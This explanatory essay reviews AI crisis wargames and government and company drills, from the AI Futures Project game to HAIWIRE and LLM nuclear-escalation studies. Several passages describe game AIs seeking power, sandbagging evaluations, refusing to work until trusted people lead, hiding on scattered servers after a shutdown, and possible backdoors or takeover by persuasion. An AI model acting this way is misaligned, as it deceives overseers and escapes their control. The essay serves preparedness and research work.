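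The other players don't see the result, so they have to judge the AI by its words, its actions and their own safety tests. In Intelligence Rising, AI is a technology that teams acquire, and a roll at the end determines whether it is safe. The AI Futures Project has in effect moved that roll to the beginning and given the result to the person playing the AI, who has several hours to act on it. That player can bargain, hide things and take sides, so the others have to decide in almost every round whether to believe the AI. Players didn't face that decision in RAND's Robot Insurgency, because the rogue agents never spoke.

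Even diligent safety testing may reveal little about whether an AI is aligned. In one game, the AI sought power but kept within certain ethical limits. The American companies' tests missed this because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. To use invented figures, suppose a company initially thinks there is an even chance that its AI is aligned. If an aligned AI passes the tests 95% of the time and a misaligned one passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the AI is aligned only to 51%. If a misaligned AI passed just 20% of the time, a pass would raise the chance to 83%.

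Players have also mistaken an aligned AI for a misaligned one. In another game, whenever the makers of the Western side's AI tried to measure its abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. The other Western players were horrified and assumed that it was misaligned. The AI player explained afterwards that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

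Some AI players have refused to cooperate. After the Trump administration took over the leading company in one game, the American AI stopped improving AI until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. In another game all the AIs were misaligned, but they were more cautious than their makers and mostly declined to build superintelligent successors, because they doubted that they could control them. Moves like these are the best argument for having someone play the AI, since a designer probably wouldn't have written them into a technology tree.

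Adler points out that the person playing the AI isn't a superintelligence, so a real one would probably have better plans. The facilitator can make up for this by granting the AI abilities that the player lacks, but then has to decide what those abilities achieve. If the player announces that the AI will talk the president into something, nobody at the table can produce the superhuman argument, so the facilitator has to rule on whether it works.

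A lot depends on such rulings. One player concluded that AIs could in effect take over by persuasion quite early in a game, once everybody important had an AI adviser and the AIs could exploit quarrels among the humans. But the player wasn't sure real AIs would be as persuasive.

One person also has to stand for millions of copies of the AI. The organisers partly allow for this by letting copies have different system prompts, the instructions an operator gives a model, and these copies have sometimes come into conflict. One critic expected real AIs to get most of their goals from such instructions, which would mean thousands or millions of AIs with different goals. An organiser replied that what matters is who has the computing power. In the game they were discussing, the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, so the rest could cause trouble but not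 decide much. That is a fair answer for this game, but a game that began with computing power spread more evenly might go quite differently.

### A good ending that depended on the first roll

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, played an early version in November 2024 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. His *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024) recounts this version, in which AI progress took off in 2026. Mowshowitz played OpenAI and tried to do what its chief executive, Sam Altman, would do. When the American AI projects merged, a die roll decided who would run the combined project. Altman lost the roll, and Mowshowitz played Elon Musk for the rest of the game.

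Mowshowitz, playing Altman, gave OpenAI's alignment team what it insisted on, but no more. At one point OpenAI tried to warn the president about the AI, but the player in that role was busy with a geopolitical crisis and didn't respond. The player representing NATO and other US allies kept joking about how irrelevant those allies had made themselves.

In the end, everybody handed their decisions over to the AIs. The AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned, without manipulating anyone, because each player expected to lose otherwise to somebody else who delegated. The players agreed on a pause late in the game, but it was too loose to work. The game ended well because the first roll had given the AIs something close to true morality. Mowshowitz thinks misaligned AIs are far more likely in such a scenario, and that the game would have ended badly with them.

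Mowshowitz's main lesson was that players felt even more pressure than he expected to trust the AIs and accept disaster if they turned out to be misaligned. Fear of rivals may also explain why no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. Another lesson was that players who might have been lucky with their AI still have to avoid ruining a future that would otherwise go well, for instance by starting a war.

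If delegation is nearly universal, the share of games that end well depends mostly on how often the dice make the AI aligned. Suppose players always delegate, the AI is aligned in one game out of five, and humans ruin a quarter of those games. Then 15% of all games end well. More careful humans could raise that to 20% at most, while a designer who made aligned AIs twice as common would raise it to 30%. The players' reasons for delegating are therefore much more informative than the ending.

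### Unplugging every server

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* includes a player's account of a later game in Washington. The group included well-known AI thinkers and current or former senior officials. The AI went openly rogue, which gave the humans the clear warning that people worried about AI often hope for. The players responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging all the servers.

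RAND's players had doubted that their government could carry out even a national shutdown. The Washington players carried out an international one but still concluded that they had lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by the time they finished, a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few scattered computers.

The hidden AI hadn't beaten anybody when the game stopped. The players talked it over and largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, perhaps by hacking, manipulating people or using some method they hadn't thought of. A group that doubted an AI could rebuild its power from a few scattered machines might have scored the same events as a narrow win.

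The player thinks the shutdown may have hurt the humans' chances, because they had also unplugged every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. For the final safety roll in Intelligence Rising, however, the designers assume that trustworthy AIs can't contain an untrustworthy one. To use other AIs against the rogue one, the Washington group would have had to decide which to trust just after one had turned on its makers. The player also worries that the defending AIs might lose if they only follow simple, predictable instructions, and that giving them more freedom could mean hurrying to hand them power.

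### When one government wants a pause

The standard game doesn't require anyone to play an unusually wise government. Most games end with the development of superintelligence. Governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel", as the AI Futures Project puts it, and let the leading company take power. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have reached a third world war.

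In another variant, the US government is much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers really expect, and it leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The premise is similar to that of *AI 2040*, the project's July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents that scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise by assumption, while other countries behave believably and try to thwart it when they have reason to.

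One player has taken part in both a pause game like this and its counterpart, "Optimal China", in which China's government is the worried and competent one.

| | Standard game | Worried US government | Worried Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pushes for a pause | Up to the players | The United States | China |
| Bargaining position | The United States is ahead, with China close behind | The leader offers the follower a deal | The follower has little to offer the leader |
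| Ending | Varies; usually superintelligence, aligned or not | The humans pause and win easily | The AIs win easily |

The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. When the worried US government proposed a pause, it could expect to win the race if talks failed, though at some risk of an AI takeover, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China couldn't get economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the Optimal China game, the worried Chinese government had no such leverage over a US government that was ahead in the race and didn't care about the risk.

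Invented numbers make the asymmetry clearer. Suppose the future is worth 100 points, the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race and China has 20%, and the race ends in catastrophe for everyone with probability *r*. Racing is then worth 80(1 − *r*) points to the United States and 20(1 − *r*) to China. If a pause is safe and splits the future equally, China should always accept it, but the United States should accept only if it thinks *r* is above 37.5%. A deal therefore depends mainly on how alarmed Washington is, because China already wants one.

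With the same numbers, China could still have secured an agreement by offering the United States 75 points and keeping 25. The United States would have done better to accept as long as it thought *r* was above about 6%, and China would still have gained. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively, and an organiser wanted to try the variant again with China pressing for a deal early. The result may therefore partly reflect how one person played China on one afternoon. The AIs in the two games may also have had different values, so it is hard to attribute the humans' win to the pause alone.

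The Optimal China game also produced two unplanned problems. Non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If those factories add 3 units a month to a world stock of 100, the stock grows by 3% a month, but if strikes cut the stock to 20, the same output increases it by 15%. An attack meant to slow AI down can therefore give countries more reason to fight over Taiwan.

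The other problem arose because the AI was only partly obedient. Its goal was to follow the published rules for OpenAI's models, and the player running it interpreted those rules as putting principles such as human rights first and the system prompt second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt.

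### The forecast inside the game

The game and the AI 2027 forecast influenced each other. According to the introduction to AI 2027, about 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario. The project's *About Us* page says "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people. Both can be true, but the number of people fits the higher figure better, since 25 games with eight to 14 players each would involve 200 to 350 people, while a dozen would involve fewer than 170. AI 2027 now supplies the game's opening position and pace of progress, so a game that reaches superintelligence on schedule is not evidence for that schedule.

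AI 2027 drew on the games, but also on feedback from more than 100 people, research on particular questions and outside forecasts of how fast AI would improve. The games probably contributed more to the scenario's politics, such as who delegates to the AI and whether presidents pay attention, because players decide those things. However, new players may now have read the scenario before they play, which could influence their decisions.

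In a discussion of AI 2027, one of the scenario's authors used results from the game to defend the forecast. A critic had asked why Agent-4, the scenario's misaligned AI, lets its makers catch and restrict it in one of the two endings, when it could have planted a backdoor in the company's network or let a competitor steal its weights. The author called this the best objection so far and gave several reasons why Agent-4 might have held back. The author also replied that none of these strategies had come up in the wargames, but conceded that the players might have lacked imagination. The concession seems right, because what people fail to think of in half an hour of playing a superintelligence doesn't show what a real one would overlook.

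This problem does not undermine the organisers' stated purpose, which is modest. They say the game simulates the development of AGI, and that they and many participants have found it helpful for thinking about how AGI might go. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played it, as have congressional staff and journalists. People can learn a lot from working through the consequences of an assumption, even one that turns out to be wrong. The problem would matter if someone counted the endings and treated the total as a forecast.

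A better test would change the assumptions one at a time. The project's first scenario put superintelligence in 2027, while *AI 2040* puts it in 2030 if governments do nothing. Starting the game three years later would change little by itself, but lengthening the period before superintelligence from nine months to three years would give governments 12 three-month rounds instead of three. Changing the players might matter just as much. Mowshowitz heard that the one group with something like a national security background had played a game that was "rather hopeful in key ways", and wanted to know whether that would happen again. If it did, the usual endings would be partly a result of inviting people who already work on AI.

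### Quick rulings and a bigger game

As in Intelligence Rising, the facilitator has to rule on unfamiliar plans within minutes. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, one player wished they could trust the game to respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that its responses depended on what a game master had time to decide. The same player thought they had perhaps learned about as much from The Endgame, a 90-minute game by D. Scott Phoenix, as from more than six hours of the AI Futures Project's game.

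Nobody from the project answered the complaint there. Elsewhere, an organiser has encouraged players to design their own variants, which would at least show how much the results depend on one team's rulings. Contrary Research instead used an AI model as game master, and no dice, in a game inspired by AI 2027.

The Endgame had the same problem on a larger scale. In a test in Berkeley, about 40 people played three rounds in teams, including a three-person team for the AI. Some players weren't sure whether that team was a superintelligence or a group of humans misusing powerful models. Only the game master's discretion limited what a team could do in a turn, so OpenAI could declare the release of a new model. The United States and China went to war early on. A team called "The Public" spent two rounds complaining and then attempted a coup, which was still unresolved when the game ended.

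The game designer who wrote the piece would give teams limited resources such as computing power, talent and money. The AI team would start with few abilities and gain more as companies built better models, but the other teams wouldn't know exactly how strong it had become. With these rules, the game would depend less on the game master's mood, but players would need longer to learn it.

### The same game with chickens

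Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures Project's game for animal advocates. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds over three hours in Warsaw. Their scenario began in January 2029, with China using AI to run caged chicken farms at home and across parts of Africa. American companies achieved AGI after the second round.

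The advocates' usual methods mostly failed. Campaigns in Africa could not compete with cheap, plentiful chicken, and the United States banned cultivated meat in the first round. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until AGI made them replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. Some advocacy groups did receive enormous donations from AI company staff who had become rich.

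By the last round the United States and China were close to a world war, and Sentient Futures reports that all its runs headed the same way. This supports the AI Futures Project's accounts of escalation less than the very different players and subject might suggest, because Sentient Futures started from the project's game, received its early guidance and kept the race between the two countries. Sentient Futures would now make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. Its list of roles includes governments, AI companies, farmers, funders and the media, but not AI systems, so the players seem to have come close to war without a scheming AI to push them there.

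## Exercises that governments and AI companies hold for themselves

Outside researchers designed the exercises described so far, and many of the people who played officials and executives had never held those jobs. Governments and AI companies also hold their own exercises, in which staff can rehearse decisions they might have to make. Governments and companies publish much less about these exercises. One of the fullest public accounts comes from Canada, where the government and a think tank shared the work.

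### Canada's day of scenarios

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people spent the day in Ottawa discussing what AI might mean for national security by 2030. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the hosts prepared the day and what the participants said.

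The event was looser than a tabletop exercise. Participants received a background paper in advance, discussed the scenarios in small groups and met as a full group at the end. The account mentions no turns or injects that would have made them respond to a worsening crisis. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Intelligence officials could therefore speak fairly freely, and the hosts could still publish the results.

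The hosts combined five possible rates of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of frontier developers, which gave 30 possible futures. They chose five as scenarios, and preferred extreme ones because they thought governments had neglected them. Three of the five involve superintelligence.

| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Some dangers participants raised | Some measures they wanted |
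| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used | Many organisations depending on the same AI system; rivals adopting AI faster | More information sharing between security services and companies |
| Precarious Precipice | Just short of AGI and mostly controllable | People forgetting how to do automated work by hand; AI agents colluding | Licences for developers; incident reports like those in aviation |
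| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Cyberwar; misjudging which side is ahead | Information sharing between rival states; agreements in advance about nationalisation |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | A nuclear strike to stop its owner; a coup to seize it | Emergency plans; new international bodies |
| Rogue superintelligence | Nobody can control it | Human extinction; countermeasures that cause famine | A treaty to prevent it; shutdown switches; records that survive without computers |

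The hosts included a scenario with controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it, although the hosts thought it very unlikely that people could control such a system by 2030. They left out weaker AI that is out of control because control seemed more feasible for weaker systems. Yet the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which involved OpenAI's models, came close to the case they left out. Participants in Ottawa mentioned colluding agents as a possible route to loss of control, but no scenario was mainly about an incident like the Hugging Face one.

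Participants considered two scenarios, one in which the United States controlled a single superintelligence and one in which China did. In the American scenario, they feared a rival's first strike and a struggle for control inside the United States, but they also debated the system's possible benefits. In the Chinese scenario, nobody named a benefit, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several justified the difference by describing the United States as Canada's ally. When somebody asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some suggested hoping to be on Washington's good side. Canada would control neither system, so it needs a better plan, and discovering that it lacked one was probably one of the day's more useful results.

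In the discussion of a rogue superintelligence, some participants suggested using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics around the world, though they accepted that this would cause mass starvation. Others wanted stockpiles, systems that work without computers, and citizen defence brigades. In the AI Futures Project's Washington game, players unplugged every server and still thought they had lost. The Ottawa participants paid more attention to how people would live while the servers were off.

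### What the workshop recommended

The main recommendation was that governments should start preparing now for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance would justify having plans, given the stakes. They also report more specific proposals:

- limit AI systems that could greatly help attackers cause catastrophic harm, for example with cyber or biological weapons;
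- identify areas, such as nuclear launch, in which governments may need to restrict automation;
- negotiate arms-control agreements among the leading AI powers;
- prevent any one faction, company or country from using AI to take control;
- stop anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable.

In the closing session, participants suggested steps that a government could take sooner. They wanted an office responsible for AI, protection for whistleblowers, and international monitoring of AI capabilities. One asked for objective milestones, with a planned response for each. Some proposed designating certain AI laboratories as critical infrastructure so that the laboratories could share information with the government about threats to national security.

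It is hard to tell how many of the larger ideas came from the participants. The scenarios came from the hosts' background paper, and Cass-Beggs had already helped to propose an international convention on AI. He and da Mota had also written about a joint international AI laboratory. Their workshop report suggests that international control of the most powerful AI might protect people from tyranny, but one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands. A single international laboratory would have to be very well protected against takeover to address that concern.

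Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They think governments may need to begin both kinds now, because doing so would cost relatively little compared with a catastrophe. This argument is more convincing for whistleblower protection than for citizen defence brigades. Some of the bets also conflict, because preparing for a stall means removing regulatory obstacles to AI, while preparing for the precipice may mean an international limit on how much of society AI can automate.

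A department could agree with all of these recommendations without finding out whether it could carry out any of them. Nobody in Ottawa had to find out which official, if any, can order a data centre disconnected.

### Two American drills and a playbook

The US government's 2024 exercises dealt with a narrower problem and led to a document for technical staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) organised them through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between government and companies. Microsoft hosted the first in Northern Virginia that June, and federal officials, AI companies and security firms practised responding to a cyberattack involving a critical AI system.

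Participants told Axios that such an attack would require a different response from a typical hack. One likely reason is that an attacker can sometimes make an AI system misbehave just by feeding it misleading text. Investigators who look for stolen passwords or altered files might then find nothing wrong.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco that autumn. It simulated an AI security incident aimed at financial services. Feedback from both sessions shaped much of the playbook that CISA released in January 2025. According to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025), the playbook is for security analysts, incident responders and other technical staff. It includes directions for reporting suspicious behaviour and sharing published reports about new attackers.

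An analyst who notices something odd overnight can use instructions like these, unlike the Ottawa recommendations. But they mainly cover passing on information and would do little to help a minister decide whether to disconnect a bank. The only way to learn whether staff can follow them under pressure is to hold another drill.

European officials have also rehearsed AI-enabled crime, in RAND's three sessions, but there researchers brought the exercise to the officials.

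### What the G7 has held and what it has promised

The finance authorities of the G7 countries held a cyber exercise in May 2026. In October, Japan's finance minister announced that the group intended to hold exercises about AI. News reports sometimes mention the two together, but so far only the cyber exercise has a date and a result.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's May exercise simulated a large cyberattack on all seven countries. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). They tested improvements from earlier simulations and workshops. The group has adopted a long-term plan to hold exercises more often.

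Testing earlier improvements is good practice, and few exercises in the research literature do it. But the U.S. Treasury doesn't identify the improvements or say whether they worked. Its statement that the group "successfully concluded" the exercise could just mean that the exercise finished. The Treasury also doesn't describe the attack as involving AI.

AI then became a higher priority for the G7. The day after the exercise ended, ministers in Paris agreed that G7 experts should exchange more information about frontier models such as Mythos, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026). Mythos is an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. In June the G7's leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to examine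 AI's risks and opportunities in finance, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026).

The ministers and governors met again in Bangkok in mid-October. Afterwards Satsuki Katayama, the Japanese minister, said that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, cites a Reuters report of her remarks and describes the plan as a decision.

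The official wording is weaker. Radiocor's *G7* quotes a communiqué from France, which held the G7 presidency, saying that ministers and governors "discussed" how frontier AI affects cyber risks in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparedness. The quoted passage is consistent with a plan for exercises but doesn't commit anyone to hold one.

InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) reports that the planned G7 exercises would test whether authorities can detect threats to the financial system in time, exchange information and coordinate a response, especially when attackers use advanced AI. Governments would use the results to review their security protocols and update their instructions. Private financial companies might take part, depending on the scenario. As of 17 October, the organisers had published no dates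 or scenarios.

Whether to include private companies is an important decision because banks and payment firms run much of the infrastructure that an attack would hit. Without them, an exercise could test whether governments contact each other but not whether anyone can restore card payments. AI developers would also be useful participants because they might be able to see how an attacker was using their models.

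An AI exercise would also have to run faster than an ordinary cyber exercise. As EconoTimes points out, AI can shorten the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it. Suppose banks take five days to install a fix. They finish in time if attackers need ten days to exploit the flaw, but they are exposed for four days if AI cuts the attackers' time to one day. Regulators who meet weekly could miss that whole period.

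The exercises should also cover losing a defensive AI system. At a press conference on 16 June, a reporter asked Katayama about an announcement that Mythos would be suspended. The Japanese government and some financial institutions had access to it at the time, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). A bank that relied on such a model to find flaws would immediately need another method and someone who knew which repairs were unfinished. A scenario that involved only hostile hackers would miss this problem.

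### What companies have admitted

*OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that AI companies rehearse for huge cyberattacks that use their own products, as well as for the public revolt that Curi described for Axios. OpenAI told Axios that it holds preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

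OpenAI confirmed less than the headlines suggested. It said that it holds exercises, but not that any of them was about a revolt. It also did not say who took part or whether the company changed anything afterwards. The word "discuss" suggests tabletop exercises rather than live tests.

AI companies have good reason to rehearse the political response to a catastrophe. Wilkins cites a Wall Street Journal poll from late September in which 63% of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development, and a catastrophe would presumably raise that figure. But rehearsing for a congressional hearing mainly protects the company, and a company that is very well prepared for one could still be badly prepared to switch off a model. Rehearsing a shutdown could protect everyone else.

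Both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more practical drills in the past. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 to explain how the company would handle dangerous AI capabilities, recommended safety drills at least once a year. In the October 2024 version of its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to run exercises for incidents that included pausing training, a security breach involving model weights, and severe weaknesses in a released model, which in an emergency might have to be restricted.

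Both companies have since revised these documents, so the old wording may not match their current commitments. A commitment to hold a drill also doesn't show that the drill took place.

The incidents that Anthropic listed would test different parts of a company. Stolen weights can't be recalled, so after a theft the staff have to establish what was taken and warn the people it might endanger. Pausing training delays the company's work and costs it money, and the hard part may be getting executives to accept the loss while a rival keeps training. Withdrawing a released model affects customers, some of whom may have built essential services on it. A company that had practised only for theft might not know how to withdraw a model safely.

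### How an operational drill works

A company could use HAIWIRE, an open-source tabletop exercise about AI incidents, for this kind of practice. Participants draw a random incident and then a series of random injects, and respond to each one (Hogan and Brennen, 2024, *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*). A small group may need only about 20 minutes. As in Robot Insurgency, the responses don't affect the injects, so nobody has to adjudicate.

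The session below follows that procedure at an imaginary AI company. The cards and the problems are invented.

| Draw | Card | What staff have to settle | What an observer might write down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident | A customer finds the company's unreleased model for sale online | Who checks the claim, and who takes charge? | Security and research each expected the other to lead |
| First inject | Server logs cover only the past 14 days | When did the copying begin? | Nobody can rule out an earlier theft |
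| Second inject | The thief's login also works on the servers that run the public model | Withdraw the public model now, or wait for proof? | The only executive who can approve this is on a flight |
| Third inject | A hospital's emergency department is using the public model | Can the hospital keep its access? | The company has no list of customers who would be in danger |
| Fourth inject | A journalist will publish the story in an hour | What can the company say, and has anyone told the government? | The draft statement contradicts the engineers |

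In a political exercise, all of this might take up one sentence, "The company withdraws the model," before the players go on to discuss the effect on China, the markets or the next election. Staff in an operational drill have to work out who gives the order, who can carry it out and who it will hurt. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, but they couldn't investigate this because the people who operate the machines weren't in the room.

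Operational drills can also measure how long a response takes, whereas political exercises tend to compress time into turns. Suppose a single rogue agent on the company's servers doubles its number of copies every half hour. If staff cut it off after one hour, there are four copies. If they first spend two hours trying to reach the executive on the flight, and so cut it off after three, there are 64. Participants in a two-hour policy discussion would probably treat both as prompt responses.

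Drawing cards at random stops staff from practising only the crisis they already have a plan for. With ten incidents, 20 injects and four injects per session, there are 48,450 combinations, even ignoring the order of the injects. But any given inject appears in only one session out of five on average, so a company that held one drill a year would have a 67% chance of drawing it within five years. It would do better to choose the most dangerous cards deliberately and draw the rest at random. Since sessions are short, it could also hold several in an afternoon.

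HAIWIRE is still a discussion, however. If an engineer says the team would cancel the stolen login, the players can accept the answer and draw the next card without testing it. In a live test, the engineer cancels the login on a test system while somebody times it. The discussion is an easy way to find missing plans and unclear responsibilities, and the live test shows whether the remaining plans work.

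A language model can play HAIWIRE too. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a program that automates open-ended games, and had one AI player stand in for the whole group, which took under a minute. In another simulation, they gave AI players different professions. The "data scientist" was more likely to raise concerns about training data, while the "lawyer" was more likely to mention legal compliance. A designer could use such runs to find good questions before holding the exercise with people. But the runs wouldn't reveal that a company's emergency phone list was two years out of date, and finding such problems is one of the main reasons to hold the drill with staff.

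The Hugging Face incident suggests a limit of drills held within a single company. OpenAI was better placed to explain how its models behaved, while Hugging Face could see what the agent was doing in its systems. A useful rehearsal would involve both companies and test whether the night staff at one could reach someone with authority at the other. CISA's exercises came closer to this because they brought several companies and the government together.

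### What outsiders can't see

Governments and companies differ widely in how much they reveal about their exercises, and the public can't always read about the ones that matter most to it.

| Exercise | Status | Public result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA, June and autumn 2024 | Held | A playbook that drew on both |
| Canada, March 2025 | Held | A detailed report, published in 2026, without names |
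| G7 cyber exercise, May 2026 | Held; the official description doesn't mention AI | A short statement, without findings |
| G7 exercises on AI risks | Promised in October 2026; no date as of 17 October | None yet |
| OpenAI's preparedness exercises | Confirmed by the company | A general statement, without findings |
| Anthropic's exercises | Reported by Axios; the company declined to comment | None |

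There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of a drill on stolen model weights would show thieves where the defences are weak. Staff may also be less willing to admit mistakes if they expect the press to report them, or if lawyers could use the record against the company after a real incident.

But secrecy also hides whether anyone fixed the problems found in the drill. A company might discover that it needs six hours to withdraw a model, then either cut that to 20 minutes within a month or put off the work until after the next release. Customers, insurers and regulators can't tell which it did, so a company that does the work gets no credit for it.

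When a company doesn't publish what it learned from an exercise, other companies can't learn from it either. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology and financial companies signed an open letter calling for defence against AI-enabled hacking to be "an immediate leadership priority", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). If one of them has learned from a drill that its logs don't go back far enough, or that its customers can't cope without a model, many of the others probably have the same problem. They could share such findings among themselves without publishing them, though outsiders would still have to trust that the companies had acted on them.

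One concern about the political rehearsals is that executives who hope to shape the laws that follow a first catastrophe could arrive with prepared arguments and draft rules while legislators are still working out what happened. Keeping a lobbying plan secret mostly protects the company, unlike secrecy about a weak password, which protects the public.

Companies could reveal more without helping attackers. They could publish the date and general subject of each drill, say which departments took part, and, after repairing any serious weakness, report how long the main steps took. They could also report how many of the problems found were still there when staff repeated the drill, and let an outside auditor with access to the confidential record check the figure. This would be more informative than a count of problems found, which would make a thorough drill that found 20 look worse than a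 superficial one that found two.

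## How the design of an exercise shapes what players do

Most public evidence about behaviour in AI crises comes from exercises that researchers design, because governments and companies publish little about their own drills. Some of the behaviour in these exercises is a design artefact, meaning that it comes from the rules, roles or scenario rather than the players' own judgement.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three leading language models played the heads of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and three times a model's move led to all-out nuclear war. Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but two of its moves became all-out war because the game included random accidents, which could make a player's move more aggressive but never milder. One of those moves was a final nuclear warning, and the other was a smaller nuclear campaign.

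Payne could separate the accidents from the choices because the software logged both. Exercises with human players rarely keep such records, and no record shows what a group would have done under different rules. To find out, designers have to run the exercise again and change one thing.

### Nine features that can produce artefacts

The last column of the table gives a comparison for each feature that would show how much that feature matters, provided everything else stays the same.

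| Feature | How it affects players | Example from an AI exercise | Comparison that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts the scenario fixes | They can't prevent what the script has already decided | The agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency spread whatever the group did earlier | The same attack with slower agents |
| The menu of options | They choose from what they see and overlook what is missing | RAND's players get courses of action from an imaginary staff | Half the groups get the list and half get a blank page |
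| Victory conditions | They pursue the stated goal when a real government might settle for less | A losing team in Intelligence Rising risks nothing by starting a war | The same game without a winner |
| Compressed time | They act on first reactions and can't wait for evidence | The AI Futures Project fits a few months into 30 minutes | The same decisions in an afternoon or over several weeks |
| A known last turn | They take risks whose consequences they won't face | Teams in Intelligence Rising may deploy because the session is about to end | The facilitator stops at a random turn |
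| Role stereotypes | They fill in a thin role from news and fiction | Mostly Western players decide what Beijing wants | The same powers and interests under an invented country's name |
| The guest list | People with similar backgrounds share assumptions | Players of the AI Futures Project's game may have read AI 2027 | Officials and AI researchers play the same scenario separately |
| The umpire's beliefs | They learn what the umpire finds plausible and adapt to it | A facilitator decides whether an AI can talk a president into something | Two umpires rule separately on the same moves |
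| No real costs | They can order destruction without suffering from it | Players in Washington unplugged every server, and no hospital lost power | Some groups must first hear from a player who represents the people affected |

Several of these features encourage players to act when they might otherwise wait. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that games, unlike real life, give players a strong bias toward action. People who have set aside an afternoon to play a president want to do something, while a real president can often wait a week. A victory condition and a known last turn make waiting even less attractive.

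Features that encourage the same behavior are hard to test one at a time. If teams in Intelligence Rising didn't know which turn was the last, they might still refuse to delay deployment because a rival could win first. A designer who changed only what teams knew about the last turn would wrongly conclude that this knowledge had no effect. Testing both features takes four versions of the game: with both, with neither, and with each one alone.

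### Changing one thing at a time

League and Dawson tested the effect of a victory condition in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, both played by AI. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear weapons.

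In these games, the objective seems to have mattered more than the weapons. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they accept that they can't rule out that models learn to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favour that explanation, because the training data contains a lot about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about backing down. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model might have learned far more ways to escalate than to compromise, but use them only when its instructions make compromise look like failure.

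An older experiment had more runs. In 2024, Hogan and Brennen simulated a dispute over a province between two invented countries. They told "dove" leaders to avoid war at all costs and "hawk" leaders to pursue their national aims even if that meant starting a war. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated on the assumption that the runs were independent.

| Leaders | Runs with armed conflict | Range for the underlying rate |
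| --- | --- | --- |
| Two doves | 1 of 20 | 0–25% |
| A dove and a hawk | 4 of 20 | 6–44% |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 | 46–88% |

Two hawks clearly fought more often than two doves, but 20 runs are too few to show whether a single hawk makes a difference. Hogan and Brennen call the instructions "personas", although they are really objectives. Objectives may affect a model's play more than a background does, which may explain why Hogan and Brennen's result differs from that of an earlier study they cite, in which models took little account of the backgrounds researchers gave to the players.

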